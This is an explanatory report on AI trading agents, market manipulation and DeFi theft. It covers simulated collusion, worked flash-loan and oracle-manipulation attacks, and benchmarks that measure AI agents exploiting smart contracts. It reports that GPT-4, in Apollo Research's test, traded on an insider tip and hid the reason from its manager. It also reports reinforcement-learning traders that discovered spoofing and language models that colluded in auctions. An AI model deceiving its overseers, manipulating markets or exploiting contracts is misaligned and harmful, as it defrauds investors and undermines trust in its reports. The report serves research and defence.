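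In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". He argues that it implies a secret agreement, and the programs make no agreements. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour: traders earn profits above the competitive level, and each could gain at the others' expense by trading more. Brown's objection is stronger against the shared bias, where neither program responds to the other, than against a price-trigger strategy, which contains the threat that holds a human cartel together.

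### Pushing prices up and selling to trend followers

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarises a second paper by the same three economists. The programs in that paper can plan, meaning they estimate how an action now will change the situations they face later. The market also includes trend followers, who buy because the price has risen.

An invented example shows how the programs can profit. A share costs $100, and good news makes it worth $102. Every 100 shares of net buying raise the price by $1, and every order in a round trades at that round's final price. Trend followers buy 100 shares for each dollar the price rose in the previous round.

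| Round | Speculators | Trend followers | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Buy 400 | Do nothing | $104 |
| 2 | Hold | Buy 400 | $108 |
| 3 | Sell 400 | Buy 400 | $108 |
| 4 | Do nothing | Stop buying | $102, as other investors sell |

The speculators buy at $104 and sell at $108, for a profit of $1,600. The trend followers are left with 800 shares that cost $108 and are worth $102, a loss of $4,800. The other $3,200 of that loss goes to whoever sold shares above their value. The speculators exploit reflexivity, because their own purchases create the belief that leads the trend followers to overpay.

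The plan depends on how strongly the trend followers react. If they bought only 50 shares for each dollar the price rose, the price would reach $106 in round 2 and drop to $103 when the speculators sold, and the speculators would lose $400. This fits the paper's finding that the programs use such destabilizing strategies when trend following is strong.

Rival speculators face two further problems. Once a bubble is large, each is tempted to sell before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a trader who broke the plan. According to Dou, the programs overcame both problems with a more complicated set of price triggers, again without communicating. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) says the programs typically start from a real increase in an asset's value, push the price too high, and then sell until it returns to the true value.

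### Manipulation in other simulated markets

A single program can also learn to manipulate markets. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes an experiment in which a reinforcement-learning trader, told only to maximize profit, discovered spoofing whenever it could both place and cancel orders. In another experiment, a program that generated orders learned to spoof and to disguise the spoofing as ordinary market making.

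*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) reports that in 2020 a genetic algorithm, which improves strategies by repeatedly varying and selecting them, found a pump-and-dump scheme against trend followers. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) describes a program that found a cycle of manipulation in a market of retail traders who copied one another.

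That program's success depended on *square-root impact*, where an order nine times as large moves the price only three times as far. Suppose an order for 100 shares moves a $100 price by 10 cents, and the price stays where each trade leaves it. Nine separate purchases of 100 shares then raise the price to $100.90, at an average cost of $100.50 a share. Selling all 900 shares at once lowers the price by only 30 cents, to $100.60, so the trader makes $90. If the sale lowered the price by 45 cents instead, the trader would lose $45. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* warns that errors in estimating price impact can severely undermine such opportunities.

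Manipulation can also work through text. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a reinforcement-learning trader controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social network. The trader learned to use the posts to mislead another trader that followed their mood, and its profit rose by about 50%. This resembles the false headlines of 2013 and 2025 more than it resembles spoofing.

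Some simulations are weaker evidence of what programs learn on their own. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) models manipulative behaviour by rewarding programs for following price momentum and trading heavily, so the designers built in much of the result.

### Knowing a rule and following it

These studies test whether programs can find a manipulative strategy. A Q-learning program learns only from profits and scores, so it can't be willing or unwilling to break a rule. A language model has been trained on text about securities law and may refuse to use a strategy it could easily carry out.

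In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, ran the best-known test of whether a model would knowingly break trading rules. They put GPT-4 in charge of trading at an imaginary firm that badly needed profits, where a fellow employee gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 knew that management disapproved of insider trading, but it often traded on the tip anyway and then hid the real reason from its manager. Nobody had told it to do either. The test is evidence that a model could knowingly break such a rule under pressure, but GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the results don't measure how often current models would.

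How readily language models collude seems to depend on the model and its instructions. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Agrawal and colleagues in which language models acted as sellers in simulated auctions. They colluded more when they could message one another, and some models were more prone to collude than others. Telling them they were being supervised, or that their task was urgent, also changed how they behaved. A company could therefore reduce the risk by choosing its model and instructions carefully, but a thief could choose ones that make collusion more likely.

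### Millions of rounds of practice

The main weakness of the evidence on Q-learning is that the programs needed so much training. Dou and colleagues ran each simulation until no program had changed its strategy for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. A program that traded once a second during US market hours would need more than three years to complete 20 million rounds and about 8,500 years to complete 50 billion. In the main set-up, it would also try each order size at random more than a million times, and in a real market it would lose money on its mistakes.

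The economist Hao Yang raised this problem when he discussed the paper at a conference. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), he asks whether traders really train their programs for so long and whether they have enough data. Market conditions also change, so a strategy learned in one period may not suit the next. Firms can train their programs on past prices, but those prices don't show how rivals would have responded to different orders.

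Goldstein replies that simulations with AI agents are more reliable guides to real markets than laboratory experiments with people. People may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, whereas these programs can't detect that they are in a simulation. This answers only part of the objection, because a program that behaves the same way in a simulation and a real market can still face different opponents. Dou and colleagues' own results also change with the amount of noise and the mix of investors.

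Dou and colleagues have a better reply, which is that their programs remember only one round, and giving them a longer memory made price-trigger collusion stronger and more profitable. Collusion also survived when the programs had different forgetting rates. Some collusion among algorithms may already have happened outside the laboratory. Dou and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that linked pricing algorithms to higher prices. But a petrol station can see its rival's price on a sign, while a trader has to infer a rival's orders from a noisy market. Dou and colleagues call their own study a proof of concept.

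Other systems may need less practice to collude. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025) proves that if a market maker and a trader use simple learning rules and each tries to maximize the value of what it owns, they will reach persistent overpricing in a finite number of rounds, though it doesn't show that this number is small. Language models could start with what they have read about cartels instead of learning to collude from millions of losses.

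No one has yet documented AI traders learning to manipulate or collude in a real financial market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that recorded coordination between different firms' agents in live trading. Researchers rarely know which firms use which algorithms, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

### What the Bank of England expects

The Bank of England took the possibility seriously in 2026. In June, at the same central banking forum in Portugal where Goldstein spoke, its deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, said that the pace of AI progress that spring had surprised the Bank and that central banks should "be prepared for further technology surprises" (Breeden, 2026). Days later, Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported that the Bank was interested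 in ways to shut trading systems down.

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in November that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. It linked this mainly to cyberattacks, operational failures and the financial system's growing dependence on the same technology providers.

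A kill switch, like a circuit breaker, could help against a sudden collapse. It would be much less useful against two programs that trade a little too cautiously, because no abrupt change would prompt anyone to use it.

### A crime that needs a state of mind

Manipulation offences usually require intent. Spoofing, for example, depends on whether a trader already meant to cancel an order when placing it, because honest traders also cancel orders all the time. Prosecutors could point to the software that Sarao had commissioned as evidence of his plan. If a firm tells a program only to maximize profit and the program discovers spoofing, there may be no such plan. The firm would be easier to blame if it noticed the pattern and let the program continue.

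Competition law has a similar gap. Dou and colleagues note that enforcers look for communication or other evidence of a shared intention, partly because people find it hard to collude without talking. The programs in their study caused the same harm without either. Goldstein argues that regulators may therefore need a different approach to algorithms.

Some civil rules are broader. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that are likely to give misleading signals, even if no one meant to mislead. The rule could apply to a program that spoofs, but a colluding program's orders are genuine and only smaller than they would be under competition.

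One alternative is to define collusion by a pattern of reward and punishment, an idea that Dou and colleagues attribute to the economist Joseph Harrington. A regulator with copies of the programs could repeat the experiment of forcing one to trade aggressively and watching how the others respond. This would expose programs that use a price-trigger strategy, but not programs that share a learning bias, because those don't punish anyone.

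For those programs, regulators would have to change the conditions that make collusion profitable. In Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein says regulators could try to influence conditions such as the concentration of AI technology, exclusive control of data and the use of similar algorithms.

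## How are decentralized finance protocols robbed, and what must the attacker know?

Anyone who moves prices in an ordinary market has to guess how other traders will respond. A smart contract responds only as its code prescribes, so someone who can read the code can work out the response in advance. Attackers have used this predictability to rob hundreds of DeFi *protocols*, which are sets of smart contracts that run a service such as lending or trading.

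### An exchange without an order book

Many DeFi exchanges use an *automated market maker* instead of an order book. This is a smart contract that trades from a pool of two or more tokens at a price set by a formula. Investors put tokens into the pool and share the fees that traders pay. In the simplest design, the *constant-product market maker*, the pool holds x units of one token and y units of another. Leaving fees aside, every trade must keep their product the same:

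x × y = k.

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ether (ETH) and 2,000,000 tokens worth a dollar each, so k is 2 billion. The quoted price of one ETH is y/x, or $2,000. A customer who pays in 20,000 tokens raises y to 2,020,000, so x must fall to about 990.1. The customer gets about 9.9 ETH at an average price of $2,020, and the quoted price rises to about $2,040.

If ETH still costs $2,000 elsewhere, other traders can buy it there and sell it to the pool at a profit until the pool's price returns to $2,000. This keeps it close to the market price without anyone setting it. But traders need at least one more transaction to correct a false price, and an attacker may have finished by then.

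### A loan that lasts for one transaction

A single blockchain transaction can contain many steps involving many contracts. Either every step takes effect or none does, a property called *atomicity*. Flash loans depend on this property. A contract lends tokens, and if the borrower hasn't returned them by the end of the transaction, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including the loan. The lender can't lose money through default, so it can lend everything it holds to anyone, without collateral.

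Flash loans have honest uses. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a trader who borrowed about $2 million of a dollar-pegged token, exchanged it for another in one pool, exchanged it back in a second pool where the price was slightly different, and kept about $16,000. At the time, the lending protocol Aave charged 0.09% for a flash loan, or $2,700 on $3 million.

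Hacken's *Flash Loan Attacks* describes flash loans as amplifying a weakness in a protocol, not as a weakness themselves. Someone with $3 million could carry out many of the same attacks without borrowing. Flash loans matter because they let people with almost no money carry out these attacks.

### How a false price becomes a loan

A smart contract gets prices from an *oracle* because it can't look them up on a website. The oracle may be a service that reports prices from outside the blockchain, or it may be the price quoted in a pool. The table follows an invented attack on a lender that uses the pool described above as its oracle and lends up to 75% of the value of a deposit. It leaves out all fees.

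| Step | ETH in pool | Dollars in pool | Quoted price | Attacker holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take a flash loan | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | $2,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Buy ETH from the pool | 400 | 5,000,000 | $12,500 | 600 ETH |
| Deposit the ETH and borrow against it | 400 | 5,000,000 | $12,500 | $5,625,000 |
| Repay the flash loan | 400 | 5,000,000 | $12,500 | $2,625,000 |

The lender values the 600 ETH at $12,500 each, or $7.5 million, and lends the attacker 75% of that. The attacker keeps the loan and abandons the deposit, which is really worth $1.2 million. In effect, the attacker has bought 600 ETH at an average of $5,000 each and sold them to the lender for $9,375 each. Pushing up a price in an order book usually loses money because nobody else will buy at the inflated price, but here the lender's own rules make it the buyer.

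The lender's depositors lose $4,425,000, which is the payout minus the true value of the ETH. The attacker gets $2,625,000 of this. The other $1,800,000 goes to whoever sells 600 ETH back to the pool at the inflated prices, and several programs may compete to do so.

The pool's price was correct for small trades, since a small buyer would have had to pay $12,500 per ETH. The lender's designers made the mistake of using that price to value 600 ETH. In *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses*, Hu and Ruan (2026) trace many modern attacks to such mismatches between what one protocol guarantees and what another assumes.

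The attack also depends on the size of the pool. If the pool held 10,000 ETH and $20 million, the same purchase would raise the price only to $2,645. The lender would then pay out $412,500 less than the attacker needed to repay the flash loan, and the blockchain would cancel the transaction. The attacker would lose only the transaction fee.

### Prices that one transaction cannot change

The lender could defeat the attack by using the pool's average price over the last 30 minutes, known as a *time-weighted average price*. The false price lasts zero seconds because the attack happens within one transaction, so the average stays at $2,000. The lender would value the 600 ETH at $1.2 million and lend $900,000, too little to repay the flash loan.

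An attacker with $3 million of their own could keep the price at $12,500 for longer. But on a blockchain that adds a block every 12 seconds, holding it there for one block would raise the average only to $2,070. Meanwhile, anyone could sell ETH to the pool at the attacker's expense.

A lender can also take its prices from outside the pool. In *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*, Xiong, Liu and Li (2026) describe the two largest services that supply such prices, Chainlink and Pyth. Chainlink's computers collect prices from many sources, agree on a figure, and publish it when the price has moved far enough or a set time has passed. Pyth's users fetch a signed price when they need one. In the example, ETH would still cost $2,000 on other exchanges, so neither service would report $12,500.

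Both defences have drawbacks. An average lags behind real price changes, so if ETH crashed to $1,400 within a minute, the lender might still lend almost $1,500 against each ETH. An outside price is only as hard to manipulate as the markets it comes from, and some tokens trade very little anywhere.

Xiong and colleagues combined averaging with other measures, including a circuit breaker. In their simulations, this cut an attack's price distortion from 55.56% to less than 5%. They simulated common attacks, but a real attacker could study the defence first.

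### The bZx attacks

In February 2020, bZx, a protocol for lending and leveraged trading, suffered two flash-loan attacks within four days. The one on 18 February closely resembled the invented example. According to Qin and colleagues, the attacker borrowed 7,500 ETH and spent 900 of them on sUSD, a token meant to be worth a dollar, at the two exchanges that bZx used as its oracle. These purchases lowered the price of one ETH there from about 268 sUSD to 108, so each sUSD seemed to be worth two and a half times as much as before.

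The attacker spent another 3,518 ETH on sUSD at a third exchange, where the price hadn't changed. bZx then lent 6,799 ETH against all of the attacker's sUSD, although at the true price it would have lent only about 2,700. The attacker paid a transaction fee of $119 and, after repaying the flash loan, had a profit of 2,381 ETH, then worth more than $600,000.

The attacker on 15 February made bZx overpay for bitcoin tokens, without relying on a false oracle price. bZx let customers bet with leverage that ETH would fall against bitcoin, and it bought bitcoin tokens for these bets on Uniswap, a constant-product exchange. The attacker placed such a large bet that bZx paid about 110 ETH for each token, three times the previous price. The attacker had also borrowed 112 bitcoin tokens from another lender, and sold them to the same Uniswap pool while the price was high. bZx's code included a check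 that should have blocked any bet leaving the customer's account with a negative value, but the contract didn't run it properly.

This attack was less certain to pay, because most of the profit depended on a market price that the attacker couldn't control. After the flash-loan transaction, the attacker had 71 ETH and still owed 112 bitcoin tokens, secured by a deposit of 5,500 ETH. Buying the tokens back took two days and cost 4,378 ETH, which brought the total profit to 1,194 ETH. If a bitcoin token had risen from about 39 ETH to more than 49, recovering the deposit would have cost more than the deposit was worth.

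Qin and colleagues also calculated how much the attackers could have made by choosing better amounts. They described each step as a function of the contracts' balances and used a standard optimization program, which found the best amounts in about a hundredth of a second.

| Attack | Actual profit | Best profit in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 February | 1,194 ETH | 2,779 ETH |
| 18 February | 2,381 ETH | 6,324 ETH |

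Qin and colleagues tested the improved version of the later attack on a private copy of the blockchain, and it made nearly as much as the model predicted. But it needed more computation than one block allowed in February 2020, and a version that used less made 4,167 ETH. The program chose only the amounts, because the researchers took the sequence of steps from the real attacks. Finding a sequence that works is usually harder than choosing the amounts, and researchers have since given that task to AI agents.

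### Borrowed votes at Beanstalk

A protocol can also lose its money through a vote. Beanstalk issued a token that was meant to stay at one dollar, and people who deposited tokens received votes on changes to its code. Once a proposal had been public for a day, holders of two thirds of the votes could enact it immediately.

In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal that would send Beanstalk's funds to the attacker. A day later, in a single transaction, the attacker took flash loans of about $1 billion, deposited the money in Beanstalk to get more than two thirds of the votes, approved the proposal, collected the funds and repaid the loans. Beanstalk and its users lost about $181 million. The attacker kept less than half of that, because much of the rest was the value of Beanstalk's own tokens, which collapsed.

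Voting by deposit assumes that people with many votes will suffer if the protocol fails, but someone who holds the deposit for a single transaction will not. Companies avoid a similar problem by giving votes to whoever owned the shares on an earlier date, and a protocol can do the same. It can also require a delay between a vote and its effect, to give people time to notice a malicious proposal and withdraw their money.

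Delays that protect a lending protocol against a sudden hostile vote may also slow its response to a falling market. Zbandut and Goldstein (2026), in *Vault as a credit instrument*, point out that these delays keep the people who run the protocol from changing its settings during a crisis.

Beanstalk's attacker had to make one guess about people, which was that too few users would recognize the danger and act on it during the day the proposal was public. Nobody could intervene once the final transaction began.

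### Manipulation in the open at Mango Markets

In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg attacked Mango Markets over many transactions, using millions of dollars of his own. Mango let customers trade perpetual futures and borrow against their accounts, including unrealized profits. Eisenberg sold a huge number of futures on MNGO, Mango's own token, from one of his accounts to another. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges that Mango's oracle used to price it. Few people traded the token, so its price rose more than tenfold in less than an hour.

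Eisenberg needed two accounts so that he could borrow against the profit in one and abandon the loss in the other. As an invented example, suppose one account buys futures on 400 million tokens from the other at 4 cents each. If the price reaches 40 cents, the buyer's account shows a profit of $144 million. The seller's account shows an equal loss, but its owner can lose only what is in it. Eisenberg borrowed about $110 million of other customers' cryptocurrency against his profitable account and didn't repay it.

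The oracle reported prices that people were paying, so outside prices alone didn't protect Mango. A limit on how much anyone could borrow against such a thinly traded token would have helped more. Averaging prices over several hours would also have made the attack much more expensive.

Unlike the bZx attackers, Eisenberg was exposed to other traders throughout. Anyone who owned MNGO could have sold it to him as the price rose. If enough of them had done so before he borrowed, the scheme would have failed and left him with overpriced tokens. He had to judge how much MNGO others would sell and how quickly the people running Mango would react. They paused the platform, but only after he had taken the money.

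Eisenberg called this a legal trading strategy. In 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice described the case as its first involving open-market cryptocurrency manipulation. In May 2025 the judge, Arun Subramanian, threw out the two commodities convictions and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported. He ruled that prosecutors had brought the commodities charges in the wrong district, which left them free to bring those charges again.

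The acquittal depended on whether Eisenberg had deceived anyone. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that its "borrow" function required users to repay. The platform also measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg hadn't lied about it. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that prosecutors responded in December 2025 by arguing that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes repayment, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid.

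The ruling in Eisenberg's case only partly supports the idea that "code is law", meaning that anything a smart contract permits is allowed. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge considered what Mango's code permitted when he assessed Eisenberg's conduct on Mango, but judged the purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market.

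### From false prices to faulty logic

Manipulation of oracles, the price feeds that protocols rely on, no longer accounts for most of the money lost in flash-loan attacks. *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports on a study by Tim Hall and Remo Stieger in the *Journal of Financial Crime*. They examined 20.63 billion transactions on seven blockchains and found 72 flash-loan attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, with total losses of $1.211 billion. Flaws in protocols' own logic accounted for 28% of the losses up to January 2022 and 55% after that. Oracle manipulation accounted for the rest.

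A few large robberies strongly affect these percentages. The study's largest loss, $197 million, matches the 2023 attack on the lender Euler, and its only governance attack, at $181 million, matches Beanstalk. Both took place in the later period. If the study counts both as logic flaws, they make up more than half of that period's losses from such flaws, since those losses must total less than $666 million (55% of $1.211 billion) and the two attacks together took $378 million. The shift in money lost is real, but attackers as a group may not have changed their methods as much.

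Hall and Stieger call flash-loan attacks a significant threat but "not existential". Losses exceeded 0.5% of the amount borrowed through flash loans in only one six-month period. Flash-loan attacks caused only 18% of the $6.568 billion lost in the successful DeFi attacks that Hall and Stieger counted. *FlashShield* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of reported flash-loan attacks at 135 by November 2025, which made them the fourth most common method of attacking blockchain systems.

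In November 2025, an attacker exploited a small logic flaw in Balancer, an automated market maker, and took by most estimates more than $100 million from its pools on several blockchains. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, lists the cause as a loss of precision from rounding.

Smart contracts calculate in whole numbers of very small units, so they often have to round. This hardly matters when a pool holds billions of units, but rounding 17.6 units down to 17 is an error of more than 3%. The attacker who robbed Balancer first traded until a pool held only a handful of units of one token, then made many small trades whose rounding errors added up. These errors made the pool's contract undervalue its contents, so the attacker could buy claims on the pool too cheaply. Balancer let traders settle their debts at the end of a series of trades, which served the same purpose as a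 flash loan.

The mistake in this case was in how the program carried out the arithmetic, and the pool's formula was mathematically sound. No oracle supplied a false price, so neither averages nor outside prices would have helped. Balancer's code had been public for years and several security companies had audited it, but the attacker found an error they had missed.

Smaller robberies continue. In November 2026 someone took about $308,000 from the lending protocol MORE in roughly ten transactions, according to EconoTimes' *MORE’s Wrapped Flow (WFLOW) Reserve Loses About $308,000 in Exploit*. A flash loan had led to the liquidation of a position there, leaving a debt without enough collateral. The exchange Bunni lost less than Balancer, $8.4 million, to a flash-loan attack, but shut down in October 2025 because it couldn't afford to relaunch safely.

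### Reading rules instead of predicting traders

Qin and colleagues compare an atomic transaction to a lock on every market it uses, because nobody else can trade there until the last step is complete. Reflexivity, which makes ordinary markets hard to predict, disappears while the lock lasts. The lender in the invented example reacts to the false price exactly as its code specifies. The attacker therefore doesn't need to predict tomorrow's ETH price or judge what the price should be today.

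The attacker mainly has to know which contracts rely on which others, how each one handles unusual inputs, and how the balances change at each step. Hu and Ruan say that people who attack applications often need only an ordinary account, the skill to combine transactions, and money from a flash loan. The attack therefore depends almost entirely on information. If somebody else's trade changes the balances after the attacker's private test but before the real attempt, the transaction can cancel itself, and the attacker loses only a fee. The main competitive danger is that a rival program copies the transaction while it is waiting to be processed.

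Attackers often have to give up this protection. Xi, Wang and Pattabiraman found in *POMABuster* that oracle manipulation attacks on Ethereum spread over several transactions have become much more frequent than attacks within one. A single flash loan can't maintain a false price from one transaction to the next, and other traders have time to push the price back. The attacker then needs money and some understanding of how people trade, as at Mango.

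Even a single-transaction attack may take a lot of insight to discover. An attacker can learn from the code what a contract does, but not what its authors meant it to do, and has to find a case where the two differ. Attacks that use a false oracle price follow a pattern that has been well known since 2020, so attackers know what to look for. The flaw at Balancer was harder to find because each rounding error was harmless on its own.

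An attacker who reuses someone else's discovery needs to know much less. Developers often build new protocols by copying old ones, including any flaws. *DeFiScreener* (Cao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects, Utopia and FFIST, that shared the same faulty function. Attackers robbed both on 20 July 2023, seven hours apart. By the second robbery, the blockchain already held a public record of how the first one had worked.

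## Can AI agents find and exploit flaws in financial code?

To steal from a smart contract, a thief has to find a flaw, plan a series of transactions that exploits it, and carry them out. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether an AI agent can do all three alone. They can easily measure its success by running its attack on a private copy of the blockchain and counting the money it steals.

### SCONE-bench

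Xiao, Killian and colleagues built the test SCONE-bench in a research programme with Anthropic. It consists of 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum and two similar blockchains. The test excludes thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people.

For each contract, the agent gets a local copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen block, along with the contract's code and balances. It has 60 minutes to write a script that takes money. It starts with a million of the blockchain's own coins, so it rarely needs a flash loan. The script succeeds if it gains at least 0.1 coins, which rules out trivial profits. The researchers convert the gain into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

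Ten models each had eight attempts at every contract. Together they exploited 207 contracts, or 51%, and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

Much of that total may reflect memorization, because the contracts come from a public collection of working exploit scripts that the models could have read in training. The researchers separately counted the contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these 34 contracts, worth up to $4.6 million. This sum is far smaller, but it is better evidence of what the agents could steal from a contract whose flaw nobody had yet published. The 56% success rate also suggests that the agents weren't relying on memory alone.

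Two flaws made up 92% of the $4.6 million, and the other 17 averaged about $22,000 each. GPT-5 took $1.12 million from one of the two, a flaw in a token called FPC. Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from the same flaw by attacking every pool that traded the token, which accounted for most of its $3.7 million total across all contracts. Xiao and colleagues report that the models' revenue doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year, but a trend in dollars can depend on a single contract. They found that the size of a theft depended on how much money the contract held and hardly at all on how complicated its code was. The share of newer contracts that agents could exploit is a steadier measure of skill, and it rose from 2% to 56% in a year.

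*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, a system that gives a language model tools for reading a contract and up to five attempts at exploiting it. After each failure, the model receives feedback on what went wrong. In one case, the first attempt failed because it lacked permission and the second because no exchange would buy the tokens it had taken, but the third worked. Six models together reproduced 26 of 36 real thefts, worth $9.33 million. Of the 27 thefts that came from an existing test set, A1 reproduced 17 (63%), while a conventional program that tries many inputs reproduced 10.

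To test for memorisation, Gervais and Zhou then removed all the functions from eight contracts that a model had exploited at the first attempt, and asked the models to identify the flaws. A model that could still do so had probably memorised the case. The models usually failed, so most of A1's successes seem genuine. However, three models confidently named the flaw in Uranium, the exchange that supplied $8.59 million of the $9.33 million A1 took. Memorisation may therefore explain most of the money, even if it explains few of the exploits.

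### A search of 2,849 live contracts

Every contract in SCONE-bench has a flaw, but a real attacker also has to pay to search contracts that have none. To measure that cost, Xiao and colleagues started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on Binance Smart Chain between April and October 2025. They kept 2,849 tokens that had published code, recent trades and at least $1,000 available on exchanges. None had a known flaw. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 each searched all of them once, in simulation.

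Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. One contract had a calculator that was meant only to estimate a user's rewards but paid them out. The other let anyone collect fees that belonged to someone else.

GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. That left a profit of $218, or $109 per exploit. If the agent had missed either flaw, the search would have lost money.

The cost per successful exploit is falling quickly. Each generation of Claude models used 22% fewer tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) per successful exploit than the last, and the number fell by about two thirds in six months. The table applies those reductions to GPT-5's search.

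| Cost per contract | Cost of the search | Total profit | Profit per exploit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.22, as measured | $3,476 | $218 | $109 |
| 22% lower | $2,711 | $983 | $491 |
| 66% lower | $1,189 | $2,505 | $1,253 |

Cutting the search's cost by two thirds would raise the profit more than elevenfold, because the original margin was thin. But the savings come from successful exploits, while nearly all of the search's cost went on contracts where the agent found nothing. An attacker might save more by skipping unpromising contracts.

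Cheap searches also attract rivals. If an equally good competitor reached half of the flaws first, the searcher could expect to take only $1,847, which would mean a loss of about $1,630 at the original cost and a profit of about $660 at the lowest cost in the table. The agents did have competition, since an attacker took about $1,000 from the second contract four days after they had found its flaw. A flaw's value also depends on timing. The first flaw was worth about $2,500 in October but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available to trade against.

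### Twelve newer thefts

Anthropic repeated the test in May 2026 with 12 thefts that became public after January 1, later than any of the tested models' training data. Each model again had eight attempts per contract. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulation. The next-best model took about $20 million.

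Revenue had doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. At that rate it would pass $5 trillion within a year, but Gervais and Zhou estimate that all of DeFi holds just over $111 billion, so the trend can't last long. It again depends on a few large contracts. One of the 12 was Truebit, a protocol from which a real attacker took about $26 million. Only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 could exploit it, so it probably accounts for much of their lead over older models. The perfect score is stronger evidence of progress than the dollar figure, although 12 contracts is a small sample.

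Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back from general release largely because it was good at developing exploits. Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar ability to become widely available between November 2026 and May 2027.

### Why other agents failed 110 times

Another test gave a much less alarming result. In February 2026, OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released EVMbench, which tests agents separately on finding flaws and exploiting them. The best agent found 45.6% of 120 flaws from past code audits and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. The three companies concluded that finding flaws was harder than exploiting them.

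Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, came to the opposite conclusion. Most of EVMbench's flaws are old enough for the models to have read about them, so the researchers collected 22 real thefts that happened after the release of every model they tested. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade. But when five agents each tried to exploit all 22, with six hours per case, none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents spent most of their time reading code without settling on a plan. Some gave up after several failed transactions or couldn't put the steps of an attack together.

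| Test | Model | Thefts newer than the model | Exploited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCONE-bench, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 13 |
| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | Five models | 22 | 0 |
| SCONE-bench, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 12 |

The models that failed were mostly newer than Opus 4.5, so a lack of ability probably doesn't fully explain the failures. SCONE-bench gives an agent the contract's balances, a tool for finding the best way to sell tokens, and eight attempts, while agents in the other test had to gather the blockchain data and prepare the tokens themselves. Peng and colleagues also found that the software around a model could change its score for finding flaws by up to five percentage points.

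A serious attacker would build good tools and try more than once, so SCONE-bench is the better guide to what they could steal. The 110 failures show that pointing an ordinary coding agent at a contract wasn't enough in early 2026. Attackers can also help the agent: in one of EVMbench's own experiments, an agent's exploit score rose from 65.2% to 95.7% when people gave it hints.

### How much real theft has AI done?

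As with the supposed AI traders, the blockchain doesn't show whether a person or a program was behind a theft, so claims that AI was involved rest on indirect evidence.

In June 2026, the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis released a report on thefts from *unverified* contracts, whose developers have not published the source code. Anyone can still see the machine instructions that the blockchain runs. Decompilers, which turn these instructions back into something like readable code, are getting better, and language models can search that code for mistakes much faster than people can. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* says that Chainalysis identified five protocols that attackers robbed through such contracts.

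Truebit, which handles large computations for other blockchain projects, lost the most, $26.2 million on 8 January 2026. The formula that priced its token contained an *overflow*, an error in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it and wraps around to a wrong value. BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* reports that the blockchain address behind the theft had taken 5 ETH, roughly $15,000, from another protocol 12 days earlier. Chainalysis concluded that the thief was searching methodically through contracts and moving from small targets to large ones.

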